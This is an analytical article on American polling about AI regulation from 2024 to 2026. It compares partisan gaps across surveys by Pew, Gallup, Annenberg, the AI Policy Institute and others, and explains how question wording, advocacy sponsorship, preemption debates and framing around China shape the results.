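People who doubt the government's ability to regulate AI often still want it to do more. In Pew's August 2024 survey, 70% of Republicans lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI, but 55% worried more that it would regulate too little than too much. These shares add up to 125%, so at least 25% of Republicans in the survey must have given both answers, assuming they all answered both questions.

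In February 2026, 74% of Democrats also lacked confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, and in an Annenberg survey that began the same week, 77% said it had done too little. In an October Reuters/Ipsos poll, most voters overall likewise thought that the Trump administration and Congress were not taking AI's risks seriously enough, and most wanted new regulations, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026).

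In Gallup's 2025 survey, 97% of respondents agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules. Only 54% thought the government should write rules for private companies, and 53% thought companies should work out shared rules together. More respondents wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety before release (72%) than wanted the government to do so (48%).

### Why the gap in support for rules varies

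Majorities of both parties have favored regulation in all of these surveys, and the oldest evidence is similar. Pew Research Center's *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* reports that in 2023, both Republicans and Democrats were more concerned about too little regulation of chatbots than too much. The size of the partisan gap varies much more between surveys.

Annenberg found the widest partisan gap when it asked whether the government had done "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount" to regulate AI. Vanderbilt University's February 2026 poll of 1,032 adults found a small gap in the opposite direction, with 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats favoring AI regulation, according to Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations*. The gap on a question in *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial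 Intelligence* (2026), from the progressive polling project Navigator Research, falls between those two.

| Poll | Date | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Feb–Mar 2026 | Government has done too little | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Jun–Jul 2026 | Government has done too little | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| Navigator Research | Oct 2026 | Want more regulation | 74% | 61% | 13 |
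| Vigers and Lall (Gallup) | Apr–May 2025 | Keep safety rules, even if AI develops more slowly | 88% | 79% | 9 |
| McClain and colleagues (Pew) | Aug 2024 | Worry more about too little regulation | 64% | 55% | 9 |
| Axios (Vanderbilt) | Feb 2026 | Favor regulating AI | 56% | 61% | −5 |

Neither timing nor chance can explain the difference between the Annenberg and Vanderbilt polls. Vanderbilt did its interviews during the same weeks as Annenberg. Its 5-point Republican lead may well be noise, but the partisan gaps in the two polls differ by 29 points, and sampling error would account for only about 11.

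Wording is the most likely reason for the difference between the polls. Annenberg asked people to judge the government's record while Trump was president. A Democrat could answer "too little" because they wanted more rules, disliked the administration, or both. A Republican who wanted more rules might still hesitate to criticise the administration. In the spring survey, 38% of Republicans chose "about the right amount", compared with 13% of Democrats. Vanderbilt asked about regulating AI without asking people to judge what the government had done so far. Some Democrats may even have been reluctant to say yes because the Trump administration would do the regulating.

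Gallup asked people to choose between maintaining rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as fast as possible, even with fewer rules. Only 9% of all adults chose speed, which left little room for the parties to differ. The word "maintain" also suggested that the rules already existed, and Gallup didn't say which rules it meant. The 79% of Republicans who chose the rules may include many who would oppose a new licensing law.

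The number of answer options also matters. In March 2026, Quinnipiac asked only whether the government was doing enough to regulate AI, and 74% said it was not. Annenberg's survey let people choose "too much", "about the right amount" or "too little", and 65% said "too little".

Annenberg's second survey shows how stable these opinions are, because 1,241 of its 1,320 respondents had also taken the first. Between the two surveys, Trump ordered a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models. Among those who took both, the share saying there was "too little" regulation rose by 3.4 points, but the confidence interval ran from a fall of 0.3 points to a rise of 7.1. The order did not noticeably reduce demand for regulation, though many respondents may never have heard of it.

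Republicans and Democrats share some goals for AI regulation but differ on others. In AP-NORC's October poll, most Republicans and most Democrats thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control and to protect workers. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to consider economic growth and competition with China highly important, while Democrats were more likely to say the same of limiting environmental harm.

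### Which party people trust on AI

Two polls taken within weeks of each other in autumn 2026 seem to disagree about whether either party has an advantage on AI. AP-NORC reported that few Americans thought either party did. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* described a "significant advantage" for Democrats in a September survey of 1,074 likely voters. In the same survey, 64% said the government needed to regulate AI and 26% preferred leaving it to the free market.

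The AP-NORC and Rasmussen results could both be right. If 30% of people trusted Democrats more on AI, 18% trusted Republicans more and 52% saw no difference, Democrats would lead by 12 points even though most people favored neither party. The populations also differ, since AP-NORC surveyed all adults and Rasmussen surveyed only likely voters.

Democrats' lead in the Rasmussen poll may have little to do with AI. That same month, Rasmussen also showed them 8 points ahead in its midterm forecast and leading on national security. After the election, Pew asked Americans who would have the better approach on several issues, and Democratic congressional leaders led Trump by double digits. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of the president's handling of AI, but respondents overall had not turned to the Democrats to handle it.

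## Advocacy polls and questions that force a choice

Advocacy groups and the technology industry both commission their own polls on AI policy. Their results mostly agree with the national surveys that majorities of both Republicans and Democrats want rules for AI. But changing a question's wording can move support for a policy by 20 points or more, and in one survey, which party favored oversight more depended on the question.

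### The AI Policy Institute's polls

The AI Policy Institute is an American nonprofit that advocates "a more cautious path" in AI development, according to TIME. It surveys likely voters through opt-in online panels and weights the answers by traits such as age, education and past vote.

In June 2024 the institute found that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" over moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. The careful approach meant keeping tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which few people would oppose.

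In early 2026 the AI Policy Institute polled 2,830 likely voters in ten toss-up House districts and 3,969 in eight states, for a release about competitive Senate races. In both polls 81% wanted "regulatory guardrails", while 8% in the districts and 6% in the states wanted no regulation, according to the institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails*. Voters in these closely fought places may differ from the country as a whole.

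The institute then surveyed 1,007 likely voters nationwide on 10 and 11 June. In that survey, 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans preferred a formal government review of the most advanced models before release, "similar to how new drugs are reviewed". Given a choice between guardrails and no regulation, 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans chose guardrails. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) features this result prominently. Unlike Pew, the institute leaves independents who lean toward a party out of its party figures.

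A USA Today story, which the Miami Herald ran as *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, reported that 76% and 64% "would support" the formal review. It left out the question's alternative, under which companies would mostly test their own models. Someone can prefer a government review to self-testing without being keen on either. The story also didn't mention that the institute campaigns for more oversight.

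### How the wording moves the answers

The guardrails in the June survey would stop people from using AI to create bioweapons and stop AI from "evading human control". The only other policy respondents could choose was no regulation of AI systems, with users responsible for anything illegal. The institute says it paired most policy options with their strongest objection, but in this question it listed no drawbacks to guardrails, such as slower development. The result is good evidence that few people in either party want no rules, but weak evidence that they support any particular law.

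The institute also found that 86% of respondents agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch". The question included no opposing argument and didn't specify how the switch would work or what it would cost. Its agree-or-disagree format can also inflate support, because some opt-in respondents say yes to almost anything.

Other questions in the survey included critics' arguments, and support was lower but still above half. For example, 59% supported government testing of AI models after reading that it could slow American development and give the government too much influence over companies. The full tables in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) show how much the partisan gap varied. A negative gap means more Republicans than Democrats chose the answer.

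| Answer in the June 2026 survey | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI, over no regulation | 73% | 56% | 17 |
| Drug-style review, over companies testing themselves | 76% | 64% | 12 |
| Guardrails, over no regulation | 82% | 77% | 5 |
| Support a formal safety review, after arguments on both sides | 64% | 66% | −2 |
| Support government testing, after arguments on both sides | 56% | 65% | −9 |
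| Support export controls, after arguments on both sides | 61% | 72% | −11 |

The sample included 362 Democrats and 339 Republicans, so the margin of error on each gap between the parties is about 10 points after weighting. The smaller gaps could be due to chance, and the 12-point gap on drug-style review only just exceeds the margin.

Distrust of the Trump administration may explain why Democrats led on one kind of review but not on another. The question about a formal safety review began with the statement that "some White House officials" were considering it, and the testing question described work that the federal government was already doing. The drug-style question referred only to "some officials". This explanation is uncertain because the questions also differed in the arguments they included. The institute could check it by randomly splitting a sample in two and asking both halves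 the same question, with the words "White House" in only one version.

The institute says it used split samples of this kind, but its tables list about 1,007 respondents for every version of its policy questions. The same people apparently answered several similar questions in a row, so earlier answers may have influenced later ones.

*The AI Safety Majority* calls partisan differences "negligible" and names the 11 points on export controls as the widest gap, but the institute's own tables show a 17-point gap on a temporary ban. Its chart of party differences leaves out both the ban and the drug-style review.

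The gap on a ban also seems to be new. When the institute offered a similar choice in January 2025, 47% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans preferred a ban to no regulation, according to Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*. By June 2026 the Democratic share had risen 26 points and the Republican share 8. The earlier interviews took place around Trump's inauguration, so Democrats may since have come to associate "no regulation" with his policies.

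Support for a ban fell to 26% among Democrats and 18% among Republicans when the institute offered guardrails as the alternative. Similarly, 57% of voters would keep new data centers out of their community if the alternative was no AI regulation, but only 38% would if the alternative was guardrails.

### Why the results still deserve attention

Pollsters that don't campaign on AI have found similar majorities. Fox News hires a Democratic firm and a Republican firm to run its polls jointly, and they sample registered voters at random from a national voter file. In their May 2026 poll, 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans said regulation should prioritize protecting the public interest over promoting innovation, according to Balara's *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026). The institute's figures for guardrails were almost identical, at 82% and 77%.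 The match is partly luck because the questions were different, but Gallup also found large majorities for keeping safety rules.

In 2023 the AI Policy Institute paid YouGov to repeat some of its questions word for word, and the institute reports that the results were close. This gives some reassurance about the institute's panels, but it can't rule out slanted wording, because YouGov asked the same questions. The institute also publishes every question and table, which is probably more useful because readers can look for weaknesses.

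Some of its results are also awkward for a Republican White House. Eight days after Trump ordered a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models, 62% of Republicans preferred a required review and 24% a voluntary one. The question included no arguments for either side, but it described both policies neutrally and didn't name the president.

### Support after hearing both sides

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 adults from opt-in panels between 30 July and 7 August 2025. Respondents read a briefing on each proposal and arguments for and against it before giving their opinion. Experts from each side had reviewed the material, according to the program's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*.

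The first three proposals in the table apply to AI programs that make decisions that greatly affect people's lives, in areas such as healthcare, banking, housing and employment. Two others cover deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video of real people or events.

| Proposal | Republicans | Democrats | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require decision-making AI to pass a government test before use | 84% | 81% | 79% |
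| Let government audit such AI and require fixes | 82% | 78% | 78% |
| Make companies tell government how they trained it | 77% | 76% | 74% |
| Require labels on publicly shared deepfakes | 83% | 81% | 80% |
| Ban deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 83% | 78% | 80% |
| Work for a treaty banning autonomous weapons | 75% | 77% | 74% |

Eighty-four percent of Republicans favored the proposed government test, which would check whether a program might "make biased decisions". This is the closest evidence on whether Republicans support fairness rules when pollsters describe the rules to them. But the test would also check for security weaknesses and violations of regulations, so a Republican who cared only about hackers could have supported it for that reason.

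Respondents may also have had racial or political bias in mind. Still, the result suggests that mentioning bias doesn't turn most Republicans against a rule. Their support might be lower for a law against "algorithmic discrimination", the phrase from Colorado's law that Trump attacked in his December 2025 order. A survey could find out by randomly assigning each respondent a question about a test for security alone, racial bias alone or political bias alone.

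Between 59% and 69% of respondents found the arguments against these rules convincing, including the argument that "being so cautious will hurt innovation", according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Between 77% and 84% found the arguments in favor convincing. If everyone rated both sides, at least 36% found an argument on each side convincing, and most of the public still ended up favoring the rules.

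Overall support for the test was 81% in March 2024, under Biden, and 79% in 2025. Support could have risen in one party and fallen in the other with little change in the total, as happened with confidence in government, but by 2025 there was no sign of a large gap between the parties.

Independents must have been less supportive than either party, because support among all adults was lower than among Republicans or Democrats. Support for the test was 74% in the most Republican states and 85% in the most Democratic ones, even though Republicans were at least as supportive as Democrats. Perhaps independents in Republican states were especially doubtful.

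The Maryland method sacrifices some realism. Few voters will read a balanced briefing before they form a view of an AI bill, and in a real campaign they may hear one side far more often than the other. The survey is therefore better at showing what people could accept than at predicting how they would respond to a month of advertisements.

### Preemption

Groups on both sides have polled on whether the federal government should block state AI laws, and each side has reported large majorities for its own position.

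Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, led a coalition against the ten-year moratorium that the Senate later rejected. Its *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reports that 59% of voters polled in May 2025 opposed putting the moratorium in the budget bill. Republicans opposed it by 50% to 31%.

The same poll asked whether people agreed that AI was exciting but risky and that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". The group wanted people to agree, and 81% of voters did, including 78% of Republicans. On the plainer question, 50% of Republicans were opposed, and that figure is the better guide to their views because the second statement was loaded.

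The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative-leaning group that also opposes preemption, polled 763 people who voted in 2024. The Journal of Cyber Policy's *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* reported that 55% opposed the moratorium, 18% supported it, and the other 27% did neither. When Congress considered adding preemption to a defense bill in November 2025, opponents again outnumbered supporters by three to one, according to the institute's *Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3-to-1*.

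In the institute's January 2026 report, 62% of voters said states should be free to regulate the use of AI in businesses and at home. But Toscano and Stone also ran an experiment that showed each respondent one candidate with a randomly assigned party and position on AI. Nationally, Republican-aligned voters were roughly neutral toward candidates who supported limits on state AI laws. They disliked Republican candidates with that position in the 17 states where Trump did best, but favored such candidates in Democratic states.

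Toscano and Stone warn that people are poor judges of whether an issue would change their vote. Still, the neutral national result is fairly credible because it came from a group that had strong reason to hope for Republican opposition.

TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, supports a national framework in place of differing state laws. In June 2025, Morning Consult surveyed 2,065 registered voters for TechNet. *76% of Voters Prefer a Single National AI Development Policy* (TechNet, 2025) reports that 76% preferred a single national policy for developing AI models "after hearing about options". Morning Consult also presented voters with the claim that a "patchwork" of state laws would entrench big developers and hurt small companies, and 69% agreed. Linda Moore, TechNet's president, cited the 76% figure to argue that Washington must lead.

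The two sides' results conflict less than they appear to, because the same voters can count toward both majorities. When the AI Policy Institute offered voters three arrangements in June 2026, 50% chose to let states regulate AI until Congress passes a law, 20% chose to let states set their own rules, and 16% chose to bar states from regulating. Opponents of preemption can add the first two groups and say that 70% want states to act now, while supporters of a national standard can add the first and third and say that 66% would accept federal rules replacing state ones.

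The parties barely differed on this. The middle arrangement was the most popular in both, chosen by 54% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans. Only 16% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans would bar states outright from regulating AI. Most respondents in both parties chose something far from a moratorium with no federal rules behind it, like the one in the 2025 budget bill.

Support for Congress taking charge of AI policy depends on which other options a poll offers. In November 2025, 49% of voters wanted Congress to make decisions on AI policy, 17% the president and 14% someone else, according to TechNet's *Large Bipartisan Majority of Americans Want a Single National AI Development Policy*. Three weeks later, a Fox News poll also offered the technology industry and state governments as options. In that poll, 28% chose the industry, 26% the states and 24% Congress, according to Balara's *Voters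 say go slow on AI development* (2025).

### China and other countries

Naming China in a question doesn't necessarily divide the parties. In the December 2025 Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters wanted a careful approach to developing AI, and 2 in 10 wanted rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose speed, but most Republicans still preferred the careful approach. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that most voters in an April 2026 poll also preferred stricter rules, even if America might lose its lead.

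A sharper warning about China can give a different impression. In June 2024 America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, found that 66% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats preferred policies that limit rapid AI development. It then told people that slowing down could make "China and the Chinese Communist Party" the world leader, and asked whether that or rapid American development was the greater risk to Americans' safety. More people chose China, but the question's wording encouraged that answer (America's New Majority Project, 2024), and people who gave it could consistently still want limits at home.

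The parties differ more on how much American leadership matters. In June 2026, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats said it was important for the country to be the leader in AI (Pew Research Center, 2026). Republicans are also more likely to support rules that restrict foreign rivals. In the AI Policy Institute's 2024 poll, 73% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats wanted to make it illegal to export powerful models to potential adversaries. The institute found a similar gap when it asked about export controls in 2026.

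Democrats and Republicans also disagree about international cooperation. In May 2026, Fox News asked whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI regulation or act independently. About 6 in 10 Democrats chose coordination and about 6 in 10 Republicans chose acting independently, a gap of roughly 20 points. The overall result, 51% to 49%, would look like general indecision without the party figures.

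The AI Policy Institute found a much smaller gap a month later, when 55% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans supported working with other countries on shared safety standards. Its question mentioned allies and compared the idea to agreements on aviation safety. It also included an option for people who weren't sure, which almost a fifth of each party chose, and it didn't offer acting alone as an alternative.

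In the Maryland survey, three-quarters of Republicans favored a treaty against autonomous weapons, with a United Nations agency to enforce it. Evidently, people who generally prefer that the United States act alone can still support particular agreements, at least after hearing the case for them. A pollster could test whether the partner matters by asking half of a sample about an AI safety agreement with Britain and the other half about the same agreement with China. If Republicans supported the first and rejected the second, they would be objecting to the partner rather than to international rules.
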